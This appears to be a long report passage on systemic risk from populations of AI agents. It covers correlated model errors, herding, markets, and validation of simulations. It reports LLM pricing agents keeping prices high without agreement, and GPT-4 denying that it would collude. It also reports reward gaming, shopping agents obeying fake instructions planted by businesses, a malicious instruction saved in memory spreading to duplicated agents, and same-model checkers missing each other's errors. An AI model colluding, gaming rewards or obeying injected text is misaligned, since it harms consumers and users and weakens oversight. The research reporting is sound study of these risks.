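If different companies' models made unrelated mistakes, the risk of a common shock would be limited to users of the same model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes are related, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The one from the company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

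When two models both missed a question on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

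They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate hiring. If 20 firms with the same vacancy each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so their exclusion may not all be error.

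In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, sharing a single model was bad for firms but good for the applicants who found jobs, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but in this setting accuracy helped firms more than diversity did.

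Models also give similar answers to open-ended prompts. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. On a scale where 0 indicates identical meaning, all 703 pairs of models scored between 0.16 and 0.39.

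Similarity in meaning between two models' answers was a poor guide to whether they failed together. Tieman and Markou tested the same models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair's shared wrong answers, with 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum. Pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning scored 0.141, and those furthest apart scored 0.139. A measure based on file compression predicted shared failure better. Texts that compress much better together than separately share patterns of wording and structure. Pairs of models with the most shared structure, after an adjustment for the characters they used, scored 0.167, and those with the least scored 0.086, so even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance would predict. The compression measure could help an operator choose models that back each other up, though its relationship with shared failure was fairly weak.

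The figure is much higher for forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked the now-dated models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1. Two forecasters who sensibly say 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because they miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects uncertainty about the events rather than shared flaws in the models. The human figures also came from different questions. Spiro looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters and found none, but the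 test was too weak to rule out a small effect.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a broader objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which is that models can agree simply because some questions are harder than others. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) Suppose half the questions are easy, and two models answer all of those correctly but guess independently on the hard ones, getting half right. Each model is then right 75% of the time. Someone who knew only their accuracy would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of questions, but the true figure is 75%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty on the same two leaderboards, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

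But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a misconception, the question looks hard and the misconception is not counted as excess correlation. In a second experiment, they analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation. The excess appeared only when they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest, and that the Helm data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

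The variance formula gives the same result whatever causes the correlation. If a thousand agents all fail on the same difficult case, the losses arrive together whether the case is hard for every possible model or only for theirs. The cause does affect the remedy, because switching half of the agents to another company's model helps with a flaw peculiar to one model but not with a case that every model gets wrong. The raw agreement that Kim and colleagues measured is therefore the better guide to how large a joint failure could be, while the adjusted figures from Jo and colleagues are more useful for judging whether diversity would reduce it.

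### Fixing every copy at once

A shared model can also make recovery easier. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all the agents that use it at once. If the agents used a hundred different models, a hundred teams would each have to find and fix the flaws in their own model, and some might never do so. A widely used model may also receive more testing than any of a hundred smaller ones. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, if testing made the common shock ten times rarer, the average loss in the worst 5% of periods would fall from 0.75 to 0.21. The floor would be much lower, though it would still not depend on the number of agents.

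Patching a shared model works well when the harm is slow or reversible. If the model has been rejecting suitable job applicants, the developer can correct it and the firms can look at the applications again. A patch helps much less when agents have already deleted databases or sent payments that nobody can recover. Someone also has to find the cause before the developer can patch it, and at Knight Capital the staff first removed the software that was working. Developers can't patch a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

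The ability to change every copy at once can also cause common shocks, as the CrowdStrike update showed. Nagaraj and Lee recommend releasing updates in stages. If only 5% of agents have a faulty update when it fails, the 0.75 in their example falls to 0.18. This works only if the fault appears during the first stage, and it delays the benefit of a good update. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a developer that fixes 5% of the agents on the first day leaves the other 95% exposed.

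Language models make this choice harder because a change aimed at one behaviour may affect others. Kolt and colleagues report that systems that misbehave in one context, for example by writing insecure code, tend to misbehave in unrelated ones too. If behaviours are linked in this way, it is not enough to test a patch only on the behaviour it was meant to correct.

### Herds and copies

Financial traders also fail together when they herd, which means giving too little weight to their own information and following others. In Nagaraj and Lee's simplest model of herding, each agent's loss includes a fraction $\lambda$ of the average loss of the others. This multiplies the average loss by $1/(1-\lambda)$, so it doubles if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

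If the fraction is constant, herding enlarges shocks that come from elsewhere but doesn't create new ones in a large population. Herding does create new shocks if agents follow one another more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the agents use entirely different models, and $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. The average loss rises from 0.17 to 0.375 in those periods, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. Using different models would therefore not be enough to prevent joint failure, but Nagaraj and Lee admit that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents defer more under stress.

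One experiment suggests that language models herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of finance professionals in which participants trade on a private clue after seeing what earlier participants did. The models followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. When told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in cases where doing so was profitable, so their tendency to herd depends partly on the operator's instructions.

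Copies of a model may herd little and still not be independent, because they can share an error before any of them sees what the others do. Hansen and Lee found one such error when they reversed the colours of the clues, using red for good news and green for bad. Although the researchers still stated the correct probabilities in full, about a quarter of the models' decisions became outright mistakes. A hundred copies could all be misled this way without communicating.

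To measure how much extra copies of a model help, Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a small model money to bet on the correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the variance formula the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference to the market's accuracy, which stayed between 66% and 70% and was no better than that of a single copy. The correlation between errors from four different families of small models was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

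They traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models with versions available from before and after this stage, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The exact figures may not apply to today's leading models, since the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters. The test questions were also about common misconceptions, which may encourage shared errors. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without an apparent loss of accuracy.

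Herds of human traders can break up because a trader who thinks the crowd is wrong can profit by betting against it, and because traders differ in their information, their funds and how long they can wait. Copies of an AI model may have the same incentive to go against the crowd, but the herd may not break up, because copies that reason alike will all change course together. In the El Farol bar problem, for example, if everyone expects the bar to be crowded, everyone stays home.

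Copying also weakens a common safeguard, which is to have one agent check another's work. If each agent misses 10% of dangerous errors and their failures are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time. If their failures have correlation $r$, the chance is

$$0.1^2 + r \times 0.1 \times 0.9$$

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses have the correlation of 0.70 that Begin and colleagues found between copies of a model, both checks miss 7.3% of errors. The second check therefore catches only about a quarter of what the first one missed. With the correlation of 0.40 found between different models, both miss 4.6%. These figures are illustrative, because the correlations come from answers to misconception questions, and checking work is a different task. But Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. It marked wrong answers as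 correct when it would have given the same answer, and was sometimes especially lenient toward models from the same company.

An operator can go further and duplicate a running agent along with its instructions, memory and tools. The duplicate can continue the work immediately, and the operator can learn a good deal about all the copies by testing one. But if the original has already saved a malicious instruction in its notes, every duplicate starts with that instruction. The compromise then spreads without any message between agents, so blocking communication between them would not stop it. Traders can imitate one another's trades, but a bank cannot copy one trader's memory into many new traders.

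## Prices, losses and learned collusion

Traders who copy a mistake usually lose money. If they sell a share too cheaply, other people buy it, the price recovers, and the sellers have less money to trade with next time. This negative feedback does much to keep market errors from growing, but it often fails. Many AI systems have no close equivalent, and AI systems that set prices may learn to weaken this feedback.

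### How markets correct mistakes

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how a price pools knowledge that no single person has. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know which of the two happened.

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech about AI in trading, Jonathan Hall distinguishes two kinds of trader. Value traders look for facts about an asset that its price doesn't yet reflect. Flow-analysis traders predict what other traders are about to do. Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, was giving his own views.

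Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $90. A value trader who notices this buys it, which pushes the price towards $100, and she makes up to $10 a share. If she is wrong and the share is worth $80, she loses $10 a share and has less money for her next trade. Money therefore moves towards traders who have been right, without anyone having to identify those who were wrong.

Hall describes this movement of capital as self-reinforcing. Early in his career he raced other people to trade on economic news, but programs now do it so well that no sensible person expects to profit that way. Selection through losses limits the effect of individual mistakes, but it also amplifies whichever strategy is winning, which can leave a market with less variety when conditions change.

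### When correction fails

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), by J. Bradford De Long and colleagues, shows why correcting a price is risky. A share worth $100 that trades at $90 may fall to $80 before it recovers, because the traders who undervalued it may undervalue it even more. A trader who might have to sell next month will therefore buy less of it than the discount seems to justify. In the paper's model, mistaken traders can earn more on average than well-informed ones, because they hold more of the risk that their own mistakes create. Losses therefore do not always reduce the share of wealth that mistaken traders hold.

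Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny added a second problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, and clients may withdraw it when prices are most wrong, leaving the traders with less money to correct them. Suppose a fund spends $9 million of its clients' money on 100,000 of these shares at $90. When the price falls to $80, the fund has lost 11%. The shares are now a better bargain, but clients who see only the loss may withdraw $2 million, forcing the fund to sell 25,000 shares at the lower price.

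Hall describes a case he saw as a young trader. The hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, did so well in the mid-1990s that banks and other funds hired mathematicians to copy its strategy. As more money follows one strategy, each fund needs more leverage to keep up its returns. The Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998 nearly destroyed LTCM, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Flow-analysis traders can make such episodes worse, because they will sell an asset that is already cheap if they expect more selling.

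### What could do the work of a price?

AI services have prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that a million output tokens (chunks of text) cost $0.40 from OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and $5 from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. But the customer pays the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, so these prices carry little information about the value of any particular answer.

Usage is another candidate. Popular models are presumably useful to the people who choose them, but a hiring model that wrongly rejects applicants can still be popular with employers. Ratings come closer to measuring quality, but they are very easy to give or to fake, and five stars for a restaurant recommendation can't meaningfully be added to five stars for medical advice.

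Developers use reward signals, numbers that score a model's performance during training. Each developer defines its own, so a reward of 0.8 in one system has no fixed relation to 0.8 in another. A model trained to increase its reward may also get higher scores without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Hall illustrates this with a machine that is told to maximise paperclip production and uses up the world's resources doing so. A reward signal also stops correcting the model when training ends.

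Messages in natural language can carry the most detail. An agent can explain that it deleted a file, why it did so and who needs to know. But the recipient has to interpret the message, and a false one carries no penalty for the sender unless someone finds out, whereas a buyer who exaggerates how much she wants something has to pay the higher price.

Money also lets people add up different losses. A bank that loses $1,000 on a loan and $1,000 on a share has lost $2,000. Nobody knows how many bad medical answers equal one deleted database, which makes it harder to write anything like capital rules for AI. Prices can leave out losses too, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to the neighbours. One difference from AI is that traders bear many of the losses from their own mistakes.

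An AI agent that deletes a database loses nothing, and just as many copies of it will run the next day unless an operator withdraws them. However, the operator or developer may lose customers. Selection by loss therefore acts on AI firms, more slowly than it acts on traders, and mainly against failures that paying customers notice.

### Designing the missing signal

Tomašev and colleagues propose creating a signal deliberately. Each user would receive the same amount of an agent currency, which the users' agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or datasets. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

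Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. A priority computing slot tonight is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, while a dataset is worth 20 to Ana and 60 to Ben. If their agents bid these amounts and the winners pay their own bids, Ana gets the slot and keeps 30 credits, and Ben gets the dataset and keeps 40. Neither envies the other, because each values their own item and remaining credits at 100 in total, while Ana values Ben's bundle at 60 and Ben values Ana's at 70.

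These bids pool knowledge much as Hayek's prices do. But agents with equal credits may still differ in ability. If Ana's agent can predict Ben's bid of 40, it can win the slot by bidding 41 instead of spending more than it needs to. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent. And someone could invent a thousand users to collect their allowances, so the scheme might have to check that each account belongs to a different person, for example by scanning irises.

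A separate currency could limit the spread of a crash into the human economy if people can't freely exchange it for ordinary money. It could also support what Tomašev and colleagues call mission economies, in which agents earn currency by contributing to a public goal such as reducing plastic pollution. When several agents contribute to one result, the system would trace credit back through the chain of agents. Marketplaces would issue digitally signed records of an agent's past work, which would make reputations harder to forge. However, a signature shows who issued the record, but not whether the issuer judged the work accurately.

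Critics of mission-oriented policy say it oversimplifies problems, and that progress on one mission can set back another. Agents may also find ways to earn a reward without achieving its purpose. If a currency rewards collecting plastic waste, for example, an agent might profit by arranging for more waste. Malicious websites could also trick agents into spending their users' money.

Hayek's argument implies a further limit. In a mission economy, somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as progress. People can then use the agents' bids to find the cheapest way to reach that target, but not to judge whether it was worth reaching.

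### A simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, tested a market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 assistants shopped on behalf of invented customers, and 300 other agents represented invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The assistants could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

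A customer's benefit from an order was

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $F$ is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. $V$ was twice the average price of the items the customer wanted. If a meal usually costs $20, then $V$ is $40. A suitable meal at $18 gives a benefit of $22, and the same meal without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives a loss of $18. The researchers could add up these benefits only because they had chosen $V$ themselves. For most of what agents do outside a simulation, nobody has such a number.

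When the search tool gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models did worse, though they still beat a shopper who simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

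This may be partly because the assistants rarely waited. They accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and almost never took the third. Taking the first offer is reasonable if the offers are alike, but it means missing any better ones that arrive later. Bansal and colleagues point out that it would also reward businesses for answering quickly rather than for improving their food or lowering their prices.

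Some businesses could also cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rivals, or text disguised as an instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to businesses that used the fake instructions.

The market was static, so a restaurant that lied in one round did not lose customers in the next, and no assistant learned to wait. The experiment therefore shows which errors agents make but does not test whether losses would correct them. Learning could also make things worse, because sellers learn as well. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learned complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases.

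### How pricing programs learn to collude

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level together instead of undercutting one another. Research on how programs can learn this by themselves took off with an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, published in 2020. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Such a program keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,p)$ for each price $p$ it could charge after each recent set of prices $s$. The entry estimates the profit that will follow, now and later. After each round, the program updates the entry it used:

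$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit it has just made, $s'$ is the new set of prices, $\delta$ is the weight it gives to the future, and $\alpha$ is how fast it learns. It usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes experiments.

In Lee's later experiment, four firms each have costs of 1.00 per unit. If they compete, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round. If they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round.

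If the other firms never react, cutting the price is best. If they respond with one round of competitive prices and then return to 2.05, the firm that cut its price earns $0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42$ over the two rounds, slightly more than the 0.40 it would have earned by holding. If the punishment lasts two rounds, the firm earns 0.50 over three rounds instead of 0.60, so the cut no longer pays.

A Q-learning program can learn to keep prices high by punishing a rival's price cuts, without any concept of punishment. When a rival cuts its price, a program that stays high sells little, so it learns to cut as well. The rival then earns poor profits, which lowers the value in its table for cutting and makes staying high look better by comparison. Calvano and colleagues found that, after long training, their programs charged more than the competitive price, punished cuts, and then gradually returned to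 high prices. The programs did this without communicating or being told to cooperate.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in a two-firm version of the same market. In each of 300 rounds, the two agents saw past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. They were told to maximise long-run profit. In this version, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

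Prices rose above the competitive level without the long training that Q-learning needs. How high they rose depended on seemingly innocuous wording in the agents' instructions. Agents whose instructions repeatedly said not to undermine profits earned close to monopoly profits. Agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more charged about 1.69 on average, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. A February 2026 repeat using the first instructions and GPT-5.2, a much newer model, produced an average price of 1.79.

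To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so these explicit mentions can explain only part of the result.

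The evidence of punishment is also weaker than in Calvano's experiment. Among the agents with the higher prices, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 was followed by an agent's own cut of only about 0.01 in the next round. This average comes from the later part of each run and may understate the response to a sudden large cut. But when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly changed. According to the theory of collusion, such agents should care less about future punishment and undercut more. The agents may keep prices high partly because they are generally reluctant to cut them.

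Lee's experiment supports the same conclusion. It used each company's cheapest model and ran every market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model. The third column shows how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%).

| Model | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit | Runs near monopoly profit |
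|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 16 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 4 of 20 |

After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude agents lowered their price in the next round only 18% of the time and Gemini agents 22%. High prices in these markets do not seem to depend on agents reliably punishing rivals that undercut them.

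High prices do not always depend on higher profits either. The GPT agents mostly drifted above the monopoly price and lost so many customers that their firms earned less than they would have by competing. In four runs, the Gemini agents stayed at 3.00, the price they had all happened to start with, and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. The agents could see their profits in every round, so a clear signal of loss does not guarantee that agents will change their prices.

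Mixing models had no consistent effect. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, while markets with one agent of each kind reached 2%. Lee reports that the second figure is significantly lower than the average for single-model markets, but the difference is no longer significant after a correction for the number of mixtures tested. Using different models therefore does not reliably prevent collusion.

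In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents generally earned the most by pricing slightly below the others. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given each of their two sets of instructions, the agent reminded about sales also charged less and earned more than its competitor. These results suggest how selection by loss might work against collusion. A seller that sees a rival earning more could switch to the rival's model, and if every seller switched to DeepSeek, the market would probably become more competitive. But neither experiment let sellers switch models.

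### How realistic are these markets?

Critics of the early work doubted that any firm would use Q-learning, because training is slow and expensive and competitors can easily exploit the trained algorithm. Language models largely avoid the training problem because they are already trained. They may still be exploitable, judging by how much DeepSeek agents gained from undercutting the others.

A deeper objection is that high prices need not be collusion. As Lee notes, several economists have found that programs can get stuck at high prices simply because they stopped experimenting too early. John Asker and colleagues found that the program's design matters, especially whether it also learns from what other prices would have earned. Consumers overpay either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better exploration would fix a program that stopped experimenting too early, but it could help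 another program learn that punishing rivals for cutting prices is profitable.

All these markets are also very simple. Customers follow a fixed formula, no new competitor can enter, and costs never change. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this, although their results held when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. We would expect this if the programs had learned to collude, but a rise in margins doesn't show how the programs behaved. The study also doesn't concern language models.

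Competition law generally treats collusion as illegal only if there is an agreement, and programs like these never make one. Asking the programs whether they would collude does not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

### Trading programs that hold back

Collusion among traders could make markets worse at correcting prices. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (Hall summarises the 2024 version), simulates trading programs with better information than the rest of the market about an asset's value. If these programs trade heavily, the price soon reaches that value and their profit disappears, but if they all trade lightly, the price stays wrong for longer and each earns more.

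In some conditions, the programs earned almost as much as a cartel. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to hold back until a price movement triggered a change of strategy. When there was more noise, they learned to be too cautious. The second case may be harder to regulate because there is no retaliation to detect. Collusion also made the market less liquid and reduced the information in prices, which is what Hayek valued about them.

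Hall also worries that a program that predicts other traders' behaviour might learn that it earns most in unstable markets, and so make a shock worse when one comes. The tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days. He presents this as a thought experiment and says he has not seen it in markets. A Dutch survey he cites found that trading firms mostly used much simpler methods than neural networks.

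Among other remedies, Hall suggests training such programs to follow the regulator's rule book, with a human manager who remains responsible and can switch them off. *Institutional AI* gives some reason to doubt that rules alone would be enough. According to Lee, it compared pairs of firms run by language models under no rules, instructions that prohibited collusion, and an outside system that enforced the prohibition. Enforcement reduced collusion, but the instructions did not. Training a rule into a model may work better than adding it to the instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

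## How far the models have been tested

Much of the evidence so far comes from simulations of bar-goers, traders, sellers and shopping assistants. As Holland warned, such simulations show what is possible rather than what actually happens. Researchers can check these models, but the checks work much better for markets than for populations of AI agents.

### How to check an agent-based model

The modeller first chooses rules for the agents, for example that traders drop forecasts that keep failing. The modeller then adjusts the rules' parameters, such as how often traders look for new forecasts, until the model matches some real data, perhaps the average size of daily price moves. Next, the modeller compares the model with patterns not used in the fitting. In this example, a match in the timing of price moves would be real evidence for the model, but a match in their average size would prove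 little because the parameters were chosen to produce it.

The modeller also has to ask whether different rules would fit equally well. In the El Farol problem, for example, a model in which people compare forecasts and one in which they flip weighted coins both fit average attendance. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) traces these standards to older work on agent-based models. That work also advised modellers to state how close a match must be and how far the result depends on choices outside the theory.

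Markets suit this kind of testing because exchanges have recorded prices for many decades, and the records contain patterns that simple models get wrong. One is heavy tails, which *The dynamics of financial stability in complex networks* (2011) describes as a general feature of economic systems. If daily price changes followed a bell curve, a move of five standard deviations would happen about once in 7,000 years. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by more than 22%, which is over twenty standard deviations if the daily standard deviation is 1%. Large moves also tend to occur close together, a pattern known as volatility clustering.

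These patterns rule out some models but are consistent with many others. Fast-learning traders produce volatility clusters in the Santa Fe market, but traders who never learn would also produce them if important news arrived in bunches. Distinguishing these explanations requires finer data, such as the account records from the flash crash, and even those records have left much in dispute.

Deployed AI agents have no public record equivalent to market prices, and when agents from two companies interact, each company usually holds part of the evidence in its private logs. The agents also change quickly. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with DeepSeek's models, one with version 3.2 and the other with a version 4 model. Researchers can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged for years, but companies will still replace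 the agents they deploy. A modeller can fit a market model to one crash and test it on another, but AI populations have no comparable series of crises.

Testing of simulated economies is also incomplete. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed simulators ranging from fixed-rule models to ones that researchers keep aligned with real observations. They found that both lasting alignment with data and validated economic mechanisms "remain rare".

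### When language models play the agents

Researchers often use language models as cheap substitutes for people, and they then treat any difference from human behavior as a fault. For researchers studying how AI agents behave, such a difference is a finding, and it gives them reason to doubt that lessons from human markets carry over. The results are unreliable for both purposes if they depend on details of the experiment that nobody meant to test.

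Ye and colleagues tested how the format of a prompt affects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The researchers told pairs of GPT-5.2 agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff. Over ten rounds, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when this instruction was a plain paragraph, but 23.0% of the time when it was a descriptive bulleted list. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek.

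Changing the format from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. The effect was probably larger between agents because one defection provoked the next. For DeepSeek, interaction reduced the effect. Testing one agent alone would therefore not show how much the format matters in a population, or even whether interaction increases or reduces its effect.

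Bin Tareaf found less sensitivity to format in twelve open-weight models. Presenting the same information differently changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told, or settings such as group size, did so in 56 of 111. But the exceptions were large and hard to predict. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

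In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should pass more of these checks. A claim that something is possible needs few, an explanation of why it happens needs more, and a policy recommendation needs the most. Fish and colleagues, for example, varied both the instructions and the market in their pricing experiments, which gives decent support to the claim that language models can keep prices high without an agreement but doesn't show which rule would stop them.

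### Remembering the experiment

With language models, it is also hard to find patterns that played no part in the fitting, because the training data may describe those patterns. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this objection to the naming-game experiments. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and the best move after a match, which is to repeat it, but they were less accurate at predicting that the whole group would converge.

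A model can recognise a game without using that knowledge while playing. *Machine Spirits* (2026) looked for signs of such use in simulated asset markets. It found that OpenAI's o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times across 1,800 explanations of its price forecasts, while Gemini 3 Flash used hardly any of the telltale terms. Yet both models could name the original experiment and its authors when the researchers asked directly. Testing on historical prices is no safer. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites evidence that models often recall past economic figures almost exactly, even when told to respect a cut-off date, so an agent that trades well on old data may be remembering what happened.

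Recitation can't be the whole explanation, though. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether models could state the effects found in classic social science studies and also reproduce them in simulation. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction of the effects right when asked about them, but only 0.453 when simulating them. If agents were just acting out what they had read, the two scores should be much closer.

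Bin Tareaf separated memory from reasoning by changing the payoffs of familiar games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, and so should have rejected any lower offer. Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning set the right threshold for accepting offers. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may well do better.

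In the naming game, Bin Tareaf's agents at first seemed to agree without negotiating, because they shared a preference among ten names that they all saw in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, conventions still formed in seven of eight models, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. In the eighth, they no longer formed reliably. The shared preference therefore explains much of the speed, but negotiation can produce agreement without it. The original experiment fitted both explanations, and Bin Tareaf added the random-order test only after reading the transcripts.

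### Too little variety

Simulated populations also tend to be too uniform. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured behavioural variance found less of it than among people. In the simulated supply chains of *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language models reproduced the "bullwhip effect", in which small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain, but their orders varied much less than people's. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value in an experiment that usually produces bubbles and crashes among people. The models also finished with more similar portfolios than human traders do.

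A simulation with little variety among its traders might miss a bubble that forms only when traders have different beliefs, or exaggerate a common shock that a mixed population would partly absorb. Language models also do not always follow textbook theory more closely than people do. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), they approached the competitive price less closely than human traders had, and different families of models behaved quite differently. A market with several companies' models may therefore be more varied than a simulation that uses only one.

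A modeller can add variety to a rule-based model by widening the range of a parameter. A language-model simulation has no such clear controls, as *Too Human to Model* (2025) points out, so the modeller may have to rewrite prompts, personas or the agents' memory. Each rewrite could have unintended effects like those that Ye and colleagues found. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that researchers have not dealt adequately with validation and that language models may make it harder. Bin Tareaf similarly concluded after 9,115 runs that the formation of conventions was robust, every other finding was exploratory, and none was ready to transfer to human societies.

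### Does "complex adaptive system" predict anything?

Because the simulations have been only weakly tested, more of the argument rests on the general theory, and an obvious objection is that the theory fits nearly everything. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, concedes that people often use "complexity" as a "rhetorical label" for difficulty or uncertainty. His own account has some of the same trouble. He writes that small regulatory changes may have large effects and extensive compliance efforts small ones, so almost any outcome of a new rule would fit.

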